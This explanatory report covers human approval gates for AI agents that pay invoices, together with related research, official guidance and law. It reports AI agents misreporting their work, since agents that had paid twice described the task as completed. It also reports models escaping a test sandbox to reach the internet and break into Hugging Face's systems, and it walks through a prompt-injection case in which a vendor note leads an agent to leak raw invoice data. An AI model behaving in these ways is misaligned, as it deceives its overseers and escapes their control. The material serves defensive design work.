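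Someone who approves a plan knows more about the case than the director did, and can catch a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it. But she doesn't know what the agent will find when it carries out the plan. A plan for the packaging invoice might include "update the supplier's record if its details have changed", which sounds sensible before anyone has opened the attachment.

The plan may also change. In *Cocoa* (2024), a system in which people and agents share a plan, the agent follows the agreed plan but can modify it while working. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agent systems, a plan becomes executable only after the system attaches the necessary policy and authority decisions, and later changes may require a new policy check. The company would have to decide which changes need the clerk's approval again. Using a different exchange-rate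 website is probably harmless, but a plan with a new payee should go back to the clerk.

Asking again at each step gives the user more control. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, users who had a plan also saw each action before the agent ran it. They could let it proceed, give feedback and get a new proposal, or choose the action and fill in the values themselves. However, step-by-step approval can turn into repetitive rubber-stamping, according to *Cocoa*.

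### Approving at checkpoints

A checkpoint pauses the workflow at a point someone has chosen. A sample plan in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has one checkpoint after the agent retrieves the evidence in a case and another before it delivers the result. At a checkpoint, the approver can see what the earlier steps found, but the later steps can still go wrong.

For the invoice, a good place for approval is just before the agent updates the bank details. At that point the old and new account numbers are both available, no record has changed, and the clerk can ring the packaging firm on the number she already has. The company could also have her update the details herself. *Cocoa* lets users keep risky steps, such as those that involve passwords, even if the agent could do them. Since few invoices come with new bank details, the clerk wouldn't have to stop often. However, whoever chooses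 the checkpoints has to predict where mistakes will happen, and this one wouldn't catch an invoice that the agent matched to the wrong order.

### Approving the final step

When a payment is ready for release, little can still change, so the clerk can approve almost exactly what will happen. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that the dominant practice in agent systems at the time was instead to "confirm at the end". Those agents finished the whole task before the user inspected the result, so the user would review a payment only after it was made.

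An approval gate at release may miss a reason to refuse that arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives an example in which a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

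In that paper's comparison of approval screens, 80 volunteers approved 55.0% of harmful requests with the short description and 32.5% with the full log. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered the rate to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance. Where the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the last two screens. Half the requests were harmful, far more than a clerk would normally see, so these rates may not carry over to an office. The results still suggest that people approve fewer harmful requests with a good screen, but continue to approve some.

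The clerk's screen should therefore show that the account number changed this morning, what it was before, and which email prompted the change. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends that review requests include the agent's reasoning and the history of its actions. The history is more reliable here, because an agent that has taken the forged email as genuine will probably describe the change as routine.

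### Where builders put approval in practice

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied 6,003 public workflow templates that use language models. The templates come from n8n, an open-source platform where users build workflows by connecting steps on a screen. From each model step, the researchers searched up to six steps ahead for one that might act on an outside service, such as by sending a message. They then classified the templates by what came between the two steps.

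| Class | Route from the model to an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Direct, with no person or control logic detected | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| Logic-gated | Through a rule, check or branch | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Human-gated | At least one route passes a person | 167 | 2.78% |
| Low-autonomy | No route to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Unresolved | No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

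Among the 4,268 templates with a detected route to an outside action, about 4% had a person on at least one route. That figure may be too high, because a template counts as human-gated even if its other routes have no gate, or too low, because the researchers ignored general words such as "review" and looked for clearer signs such as "wait for approval". Many templates are tutorials or examples, and a company that copies one may add its own approval step. The study shows that builders rarely publish workflows with approval gates, but it doesn't measure how rare such gates are in the workflows companies run.

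Tang and colleagues also contrast saving an email as a draft with sending it. One template checks Gmail every 15 minutes, writes replies to new messages and saves them as drafts. Nothing goes out until a person presses "send". If the builder changes the last step to "send", the model's text reaches the customer without anyone reading it. Both versions act on Gmail, so the classification may well put them in the same class. Similarly, a scheduled payment is like a draft if a person has to release it, but not if the bank collects the file automatically.

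Another template processes invoices. A Claude model extracts the details, and later steps repair the format, check for duplicates and compare the invoice with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person. These checks don't fully compare the extracted details with the original invoice, so a wrong but plausible amount could pass them without anyone seeing it.

### When the payment changes after approval

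Showing a clerk the account number before she approves a payment doesn't help if the number changes afterwards. She might approve €4,800 to a packaging firm's real account at nine. At eleven, a forged email arrives with a different account number, and the AI agent updates the firm's record. At five, the software fills in the bank file from that record. Her approval was for a different payment, so it doesn't cover this one, but the log still shows that she approved the invoice.

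*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would catch such a change. It stores each approval as a record that software must check before taking an irreversible action. When the process starts, a trusted component fixes which version of the company's approval policy applies and which entries count in the ledger, a file where software can add records but can't alter existing ones.

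The clerk then sees the evidence that the policy specifies. For a payment, this could include the invoice, the order, the delivery record and any recent change to the supplier's details. The system saves this evidence with her identity, her credentials, the time and the policy version. It also saves a hash of the payment instruction, a short code computed from the instruction's contents. Changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash. If the clerk corrects the amount to €480, the record contains hashes of the original instruction, her correction and the corrected instruction, and only the corrected instruction may go to the bank.

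A component called the commit adapter checks the record just before execution. It releases the payment only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The workflow actually passed through an approval gate of the type required on the route it took. An approval on another branch doesn't count.
2. The decision used the policy version and ledger state that the system fixed at the start.
3. The payment instruction matches the hash in the record.
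4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it met the conditions for doing so.

In the example, the new account number changes the hash, so the adapter blocks the payment and the clerk has to review it again. But this works only if the instruction she approved contained the account number. If the instruction was only "pay supplier 1047" and the software looked up the account number at five, the hash would still match and the fraudster would get the money.

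The adapter also can't detect a change that nobody has recorded, such as a break-in to the supplier's email. It uses the policy version from the start of the process, whereas Shajari's trading design compares an order with the agent's current authority. A company that tightened its policy after a payment had begun would need to restart the payment for the new policy to apply.

### Why the agent must not hold the credential

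An agent that has the bank password can make payments without going through the adapter's checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that before agents, the person who approved a change to a software project usually also held the login used to make it. With an agent, a person may review the change while the agent holds the login. Coding agents typically run terminal commands with access to the user's own credentials.

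In their design, only the adapter holds the credential. The company can give it a short-lived token that works for one payment with one hash, or block the agent's network access to the bank so that all requests go through the adapter. An attacker who takes over the agent can then stop payments but can't forge an approval. The protection fails if the attacker controls the adapter, the ledger or another trusted component. Each company also has to make sure that no other route to the bank exists.

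### Reusing an earlier approval

If the same case comes up again, the system may reuse the clerk's earlier decision. The policy version must be the same, the two cases must match exactly after the system removes irrelevant differences such as formatting, and the clerk's credentials must still be sufficient. The system then writes a new record for the current case that points to the original decision. It can't base one reused decision on another.

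Deciding what counts as "the same case" is the hard part. If a supplier accidentally sends an invoice twice, the two copies match perfectly, and reusing the approval would pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, the comparison would have to include the payment history. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider reuse safe only if the comparison covers everything relevant to the decision or separate checks cover what it leaves out.

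To estimate the work that reuse would save, they replayed 271,035 public records of people reviewing code, translations and writing suggestions. Both percentages below are shares of all cases.

| | Code changes by agents | Machine translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews that reuse would skip | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reused decisions that differed from the recorded human decision | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |

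Reuse would have saved almost no work on code. It would have saved a lot on writing suggestions, but the person had decided differently in about 38% of the skipped decisions. Adding a rule that let short, low-risk translations skip review saved another 8.2% of translation reviews, but people had decided differently in roughly 63% of those cases. The researchers call the rule unsafe. They could trace the problem to it because every record states how the decision was made.

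The part of the system that checks whether every route has the right gate made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflows, some with deliberate faults. In a separate test, the system reproduced the stored hashes in all 252,386 cases where the original material was available. These results show that the records are workable, but not how well the design would stop bad actions in a company, because nobody has compared it with an existing approval system and the public data contained no reviewer credentials to check.

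### When nobody answers

The clerk may be ill or in a meeting when the request arrives. AWS warns that without a time limit the agent can wait indefinitely, and recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. One of the n8n templates asks for approval by Slack message or email before publishing content, and passes the request to a manager if nobody answers in time.

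Silence can't count as approval, because the clerk may not have seen the request. If the payment goes out after an hour unless she objects, she has only a veto, and a fraudster could send the email late on a Friday and rely on nobody looking.

For payments, the safe default is usually to wait. But the packaging firm may charge interest or stop deliveries if it isn't paid, so the company should decide in advance who takes over from the clerk and when. The manager who takes over needs to see as much information as the clerk would have seen. If the clerk approves the payment after the request has expired, the system should ask again, because the bank details may have changed.

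### When the agent tries again

If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay the supplier twice on a single approval. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this problem in 25,930 simulated tasks with nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked the records before trying again. But when the first request was delayed, it did not yet appear in the records, so the agents often sent another. Both requests took effect in 56% of cases. When the network delivered the same request twice, the action took effect twice in 74% of cases.

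Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests unless the delay has a known limit. If the first request is lost, the agent eventually has to send another to finish the task. However long it waits before doing so, a first request that was only delayed could still arrive later. Waiting longer helps, but when delays varied widely, waiting up to an hour still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

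A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same when the agent retries. A service that has already processed a request with that key returns the earlier result instead of acting again. When every service in the simulation accepted these keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. *Guarded Commits* derives the key from the approval record, so every attempt to make the approved payment carries the same key, but the bank still has to recognise it.

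A retry needs no new approval if the key works. Otherwise, the next attempt may be a second payment, so the clerk should decide whether to make it and should know that the first may have gone through. She can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since agents described the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had repeated an action. The stronger models made fewer duplicates when they couldn't check the records (13%, compared with 28% or more when they could). They usually asked a human operator instead. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real clerk might have to ring the bank to find out.

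### Passing approval down to sub-agents

The invoice agent might give the supplier check to one sub-agent and the bank file to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information can get lost in such handoffs. The main agent summarises the user's request, the sub-agent receives only part of it, and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The bank tool therefore cannot verify that the clerk approved a payment of €4,800 to one particular account.

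A message from the main agent that "the clerk has approved this" isn't enough, because the main agent may be wrong or an attacker may have manipulated it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents never treat another agent's output as proof of authorisation. Each agent should check its authority whenever it takes a privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry. In the invoice system, the component that sends the bank file should look up the approval record itself.

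Sub-agents should also have no more authority than they need. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives a precise rule for this. If G_p is the parent agent's permission and G_c is the one it wants to give a sub-agent, the software requires, among other things, that

operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p) and destinations(G_c) ⊆ destinations(G_p).

The sub-agent's purpose and the data it can use must also fall within the parent's, and each hand-over reduces the number of further hand-overs possible. For example, an agent that summarises contracts may create a sub-agent to format the summary and send it to the user. If the parent agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software doesn't create the permission. Under this rule, a main agent that can't change bank details can't create a sub-agent that can. A main agent with that power could still pass it on, so the company has to make sure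 the supplier-checking sub-agent doesn't receive it.

Several sub-agents with narrow permissions could do a lot of damage together. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds limits on totals, including the number of irreversible effects. The infrastructure keeps the count, and the limits can only get tighter as work passes down the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lets a company require several people to authorise a delegation. For example, the clerk and the finance director might both have to agree before an agent could hand over the power to change bank details. These are early proposals, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the agreement among them as a shared design intuition rather than a settled consensus.

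Stopping the main agent must also stop its sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that they may otherwise keep running unseen. If the clerk spots the forged email at three and shuts down the invoice agent, the sub-agent with the bank file could still try to send it at five.

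## What guidance and law require at each level of autonomy

A company that wants its agent to pay invoices without asking the clerk needs to know whether any guidance advises against it or any law forbids it. Security agencies, regulators and software companies have published a lot of advice on agents, much of it in 2026, and a few laws are also relevant. Some of these documents require a person to approve an action before it takes effect, while others require only that a person can monitor the agent and intervene.

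### Three possible rules

Under universal approval, a person approves every executed action in every mode. The finance director's standing permission for payments under €5,000 would not satisfy this rule. The agent makes at least two changes for each invoice, an entry in the accounts and a payment, so the clerk would have to approve at least 800 requests a day for 400 invoices. At one minute each, this would take her at least 13 hours and 20 minutes.

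Under approval by kind, a person approves certain kinds of action in every mode, and the agent may do the rest alone. The company might choose payments over €5,000 and changes to bank details. The clerk would still have to approve these even if the agent had worked for ten years without a mistake.

Under lapsing approval, the requirement weakens as the agent gains autonomy, and it may disappear. The company might have the clerk approve all payments for three months, then only those over €5,000, and none after a year.

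Approval by kind and lapsing approval can look the same day to day, since under both the clerk may see only the large payments. They differ when the company moves the agent to a higher level of autonomy. Under approval by kind, the clerk must still approve some actions, however good the agent's record.

### The kinds of action that official guidance names

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, advises organisations to prevent agents from executing "high impact actions or outputs" without prior human approval. It also recommends checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, for example before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. Under the guidance, a request to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved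 it. In the agencies' scenario of an insider who has a patching agent clean up the firewall logs, this review would at least have shown the request to someone else.

Because the agencies' advice refers to "outputs", it covers more than the actions an agent executes. A report on a supplier's solvency changes nothing by itself, but if the company is about to sign a five-year contract based on it, the agencies seem to advise that someone approve the report first.

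The agencies ask each organisation to classify its agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They do not set an amount above which a payment becomes high-impact, so two companies could follow this advice and treat the same €4,800 payment differently. That is reasonable, because losing the money could be a minor inconvenience for one company but leave the other unable to pay its staff.

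In the introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than anything they write about approval. Taken literally, this would probably rule out an agent that pays suppliers, even if a clerk approved the payments. On that reading, approval gates mainly keep low-risk work from becoming riskier, and the agencies do ask for mechanisms that stop an agent from moving into riskier activities on its own. Their conclusion is less strict. It advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and expand in steps, which could allow a payment agent later.

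Singapore's framework, in version 1.5 of May 2026, is more specific about kinds of action. IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as edits to sensitive data, final decisions in healthcare or law, and anything that may create liability
- irreversible actions, including payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
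- actions that the user has chosen, such as purchases above a certain amount.

If the company treats suppliers' bank details as sensitive data, the forged email from the packaging firm would meet the first of these tests before any money moved. Unusual behaviour is harder to use as a trigger for approval, because somebody has to define what is usual. Software can compare a delivery route with the median, but there is no obvious median for how often a supplier changes banks.

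IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Approving every action is a form of continuous oversight, so IMDA in effect rejects universal approval, at least for large deployments.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in a notice of 24 July, after an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI had deliberately left off some of its usual safeguards for a test of its models' cyber skills. During the test, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. The notice recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". The word "sensitive" covers actions that "high-impact" might miss, such as sending an email that discloses one employee's salary, which somebody should check even though it may cost the company very little.

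An approval gate would not have been enough in that incident, because it holds only the actions routed through it, and these models got out by another route. The notice therefore recommends combining approval with minimal permissions, isolation of agents and continuous monitoring.

### Who decides what needs approval

The six agencies are clear that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is required. Otherwise, an agent that treats the forged email as genuine could class the change of bank details as routine and make it without the clerk's approval.

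A fixed limit of €5,000 satisfies the agencies' advice because people chose it. The account-setup software that Pacella and colleagues tested also satisfies it in every case the company's policy covers, because the model can add an approval but can't remove one. In cases outside the policy, the model alone determines whether a person sees the request. That looks like the delegation the agencies advise against, even if it is harmless when the model errs on the side of asking.

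It is harder to tell whether a separate reviewer model, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, fits the guidance. The agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. They also suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and that high-stakes actions need a person's approval as well as the agents' agreement. A model may therefore stand in for a person on moderate-stakes actions but not on high-stakes ones. If people list the high-stakes actions in advance and the software always sends them to a person, the arrangement fits the guidance. If the reviewer model judges the stakes case by case, an AI system is again deciding when a human is necessary.

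IMDA is more willing to leave the choice to users. Its case study of Tencent's coding agent describes a default permission level that users or organisations can set for each project. A prototype with no production credentials may justify looser settings, while a project with access to secrets or live infrastructure calls for stricter ones. This keeps the decision with a person, as the six agencies ask, but that person may be the one the prompts interrupt, who has a reason to want fewer of them.

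### Wording that comes close to universal approval

Some guidance appears to go further than recommending approval for particular kinds of action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (May 2026), written for security teams that want to use AI, recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, this covers every executed action, since each one changes the state of something.

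The next recommendation on the Directorate's list limits autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. This makes the literal reading difficult. Reading data leaves nothing to reverse, so the Directorate must expect agents to make some changes on their own.

The two recommendations are consistent if "preapproved" means that a standing authorisation counts as approval. For example, a security team could agree in advance that the agent may disconnect any laptop that shows signs of ransomware, since the team can reconnect it later. Other passages support this reading by allowing AI to run several incident-response plans in parallel at machine speed, which would hardly be possible if an analyst had to approve each step. People still oversee high-impact decisions. AI may also start automated recovery, but destructive or irreversible changes, such as rolling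 back data, need human approval.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the broadest wording in a second notice, dated 11 August, which responded to a news report about a gym's booking system. A user's AI assistant had reserved classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The Directorate recommends keeping a person in the loop to "review, approve and monitor agent actions", particularly where the agent may deal with third-party services or other users. It does not name any actions that the agent may take alone.

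An approval prompt might well have helped in this case, because most people would know how to answer "Remove this person from the waiting list?" But the recommendation is a weak basis for a general rule. It is a single sentence in a passage of advice to individuals, who may have an agent make three bookings a week rather than 400 payments a day. It does not mention levels of autonomy, and the word "particularly" suggests the Directorate is more concerned about some actions than others.

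Microsoft's *Design human-in-the-loop workflows*, a training page for developers, advises them to require approval selectively. In its example, a coding agent can read and search freely but needs a person's approval for editing and execution. A developer who copied the example would therefore approve almost everything the agent did to the code, despite the advice to be selective.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes human approval of every action at only one level of its autonomy scale. At that level, each proposed action enters a queue, and a person approves, rejects or modifies it before the system executes it. At the next level, which the Alliance calls "supervised", the person approves a plan or a batch of actions. The AI may then make dozens of changes to a codebase without asking about each one.

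### What happens to approval as autonomy rises

The Alliance's move from approving single actions to approving batches is a mild form of lapsing approval. A person still authorises the work, but nobody has to look at each change. If the clerk approved "today's invoices" as a batch, she would authorise the €4,800 payment even if she hadn't noticed it.

AWS sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions proceed with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Software enforces the tiers at a gateway that the agent's calls must pass through. AWS lists the same oversight for every action as an "anti-pattern", a common design it advises against, because it either delays routine work or lets serious actions through. On a related page, AWS also warns that sending every action to human review tires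 the reviewers and leads to rubber-stamping.

AWS's tiers set approval by the kind of action, and AWS presents the two modes of its coding tool, Kiro, as a mirror of them. In supervised mode, a person reviews each action before the tool applies it. In autopilot mode, the tool has full autonomy for trusted workflows. But the modes classify workflows rather than actions, so they can conflict with the tiers. If an agent in a trusted workflow is about to delete a database permanently, the tiers require approval, while "full autonomy" suggests that it may go ahead. A company that adopts both needs to decide which takes precedence, and AWS's own reasoning about irreversible actions supports giving precedence to the tiers.

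IMDA's framework is similarly ambiguous. Its suggested checkpoints include payments, with no minimum amount. But a €480 payment could go through without approval at IMDA's third autonomy level, which exempts payments below a set amount, and at its fourth, which requires no approvals. The checkpoints and the levels are consistent if an agent at the fourth level has no tools for irreversible actions, but IMDA does not require this.

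The companies in IMDA's case studies decided for themselves which agent actions need approval. Dayos, the software company with the support agent, scored each type of IT ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must sign off before anything happens. The agent is barred from the last 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

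The scheme depends heavily on how its categories are defined. Dayos puts "access requests" in the automatic tier and "permission modifications" in the closed tier, although granting somebody access usually means modifying a permission. Presumably the company distinguishes routine access from wider powers, but that distinction must be defined so that software can check it.

Before each run of Terminal 3's automated monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. IMDA classifies salary payments as irreversible, yet the case study describes no further approval before the transfer. IMDA thus seems to accept one person's approval of one run, with a cap on the amount, as sufficient control over a payment. That approval is much narrower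 than a finance director's permission for a whole year, but the human resources director still gives it before the agent has calculated the payroll.

In another case study, employees at Stability Solutions vet outsiders' questions about the company before its agent receives and answers them. The company expects this vetting to become unnecessary as the agent grows safer and more reliable. The control applies to the agent's inputs rather than its actions, but the reasoning is the same as for letting approval lapse.

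The pharmaceutical company MSD instead adds controls as autonomy rises. It grades agents on five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at the higher levels may need testing and a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is also building software that enforces policy while agents run, and it will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. These controls don't necessarily involve a person approving each action.

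The six agencies recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation increases an agent's independence in steps while maintaining human oversight and understanding. The organisation should keep evaluating the agent and withdraw autonomy and access after failures. The Australian Signals Directorate's July notice also advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

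Neither document names a level of autonomy at which high-impact actions stop needing approval, so both are closest to approval by kind. But the organisation decides which actions count as high-impact, and it can revise that list. After a year without a wrong payment, the finance director might decide to remove payments under €20,000. Those payments would then no longer need approval, and the company could still claim to follow the guidance. The guidance does not rule this out, since the agencies want organisations to consider likelihood in their assessments. A company that wants to prevent this could require new evidence and a named person's signature each time it removes an action from the list.

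### "Must" and "should" in Australian government

None of the guidance so far binds private companies, although a customer or insurer may write it into a contract. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added statements on agentic AI to the Australian government's AI technical standard. The statements separate what government agencies must do from what they should do.

Australian agencies must give each agent an identity with restricted access, build in fail-safes, and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. The instructions on approval are weaker, using "should" instead of "must". Agencies should maintain approvals for agents' use of high-impact tools and build safeguards into the decision logic so that agents cannot bypass approvals.

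The Digital Transformation Agency introduces the addendum as best-practice guidance. Its example of human oversight is a "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs autonomously while people monitor it and intervene when needed. In the same passage, the Agency asks for logs that support human review and approval, so it doesn't treat monitoring and approval as alternatives. But an agency whose agents use no high-impact tools could follow the guidance without any approval gates.

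### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

Suppose the company has a second agent that tracks warehouse attendance and proposes warnings and dismissals. The law is much more relevant to this agent than to the one that pays invoices, because its mistakes affect individual people.

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that employers use to recruit staff or decide on promotion and dismissal. The attendance agent would probably count as high-risk, but the invoice agent probably would not.

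Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system.

Article 14 requires that a person be able to do all of these things, but it generally does not require her to do any of them before an action takes effect. If the attendance agent sends a written warning by itself and a manager can withdraw it the next day, the company may well meet Article 14's oversight requirement, though other laws might still forbid the warning. "Oversight" in Article 14 covers approval, veto, later review and the stop button, and the companies that build and use the system are largely free to choose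 among them.

That choice is limited because the oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. A company therefore can't justify letting approval lapse, or otherwise weakening oversight, simply by pointing out that it has made the agent more autonomous. This doesn't by itself require the company to add approval gates, and it might use better alarms or more frequent checks instead. If nobody could reverse the system's mistakes, though, it is hard to see what measure short of approval would be commensurate.

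Article 14 has one requirement that works like an approval gate, and it applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a watch list. The organisation using the software may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint lock on an office door.

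Even here, the two people confirm the identification, not the action that follows. Once they agree that the man at the gate is the man on the list, this rule would not prevent software from keeping the gate shut automatically. The check is meant to catch false matches, and it applies however autonomous the rest of the system is.

Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending EU law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

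### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal is clearly such a decision, but paying the packaging firm is not, because the firm is a company and Article 22 protects only individuals.

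The right has three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The human may first become involved after the decision has taken effect, so even a decision with serious consequences can be lawful under Article 22 without anyone's prior approval.

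An organisation that can't use an exception has to involve a person in the decision. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data-protection authorities, said in its 2018 guidelines that this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies whatever the system produces and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

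Article 22 sets a stricter test than an approval gate can apply. The gate records that a manager pressed "approve" on a dismissal at 10:14. The company would also need to show that she could have refused and that she looked at more than the agent's recommendation. The 350 payments that the clerk approved without reading would fail the same test if they were decisions about people.

The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose creditworthiness scores banks used to decide on loans. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision when the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an attendance agent's risk score might count as the decision even though a manager signs the dismissal letter. Adding an approval step at the end does not always take the earlier automated step outside the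 scope of Article 22.

### California's law on firing and discipline

California has passed a law requiring a human decision in one narrow set of cases. Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, described it in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the United States.

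According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, the law bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

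The definition of an automated decision system covers much more than agents. It includes software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, if the result materially affects people. Software that tracks attendance or scores productivity could fall under it.

These duties apply whatever the agent's level of autonomy. If the attendance agent runs the whole process and sends a formal warning without human involvement, the employer has relied solely on it. If the agent only recommends the warning and the employer mainly follows the recommendation, a person must corroborate it first. This is approval by kind, applied to decisions rather than to the actions that carry them out. A dismissal, for example, may involve sending a letter, issuing a final payslip and closing several accounts. The law requires a person to corroborate the dismissal but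 does not appear to require them to approve each step.

The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact for more information, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. This gives employers some reason to carry out the review, because an employer that skips it has to give the worker a false written statement. The labor commissioner, the state attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

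The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so the boundary between its two tiers and everything below them is unclear. The National Law Review predicts that courts will have to settle the question. An employer could claim that it had no duty to corroborate the agent's score because the score was one factor among many.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even innocuous tools. The bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and job assignments, for both employees and contractors. A requirement for human review became law in California only after its supporters narrowed it to two kinds of decision.

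### The documents compared

| Document | Date | Actions that need a person's decision | Effect of higher autonomy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | May 2026 | High-impact actions and outputs; deletion of logs | Increases in steps, with oversight maintained | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* | May 2026 | "High impact or state-changing" actions | Autonomous actions must be narrow, preapproved and reversible | None |
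| Australian Signals Directorate, first notice | 24 July 2026 | High-impact or sensitive actions | Increases only as assurance matures | None |
| Australian Signals Directorate, second notice | 11 August 2026 | "Agent actions", particularly those that involve others | Not addressed | None |
| IMDA, framework version 1.5 | May 2026 | High-stakes, irreversible, unusual and user-chosen actions | Fewer approvals at each level, none at the fourth | None |
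| Digital Transformation Agency, agentic AI addendum | Undated | Use of high-impact tools | People may observe and intervene instead | Guidance for government agencies; approvals are a "should" |
| AWS, tiered oversight | Undated | High-risk or irreversible actions | Kiro's autopilot has full autonomy in trusted workflows | None |
| Microsoft, training page | Undated | Editing and execution | Not addressed | None |
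| Cloud Security Alliance, autonomy scale | Undated | Every action at one level, a plan or batch at the next | Approval moves from actions to plans | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2024; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None in general; two people confirm remote biometric matches | Oversight must be commensurate with autonomy | Binding |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since 2018 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with exceptions | No change | Binding |
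| California, Senate Bill 947 | Signed September 2026; applies from July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal, if the employer relies mainly on the system | No change | Binding |

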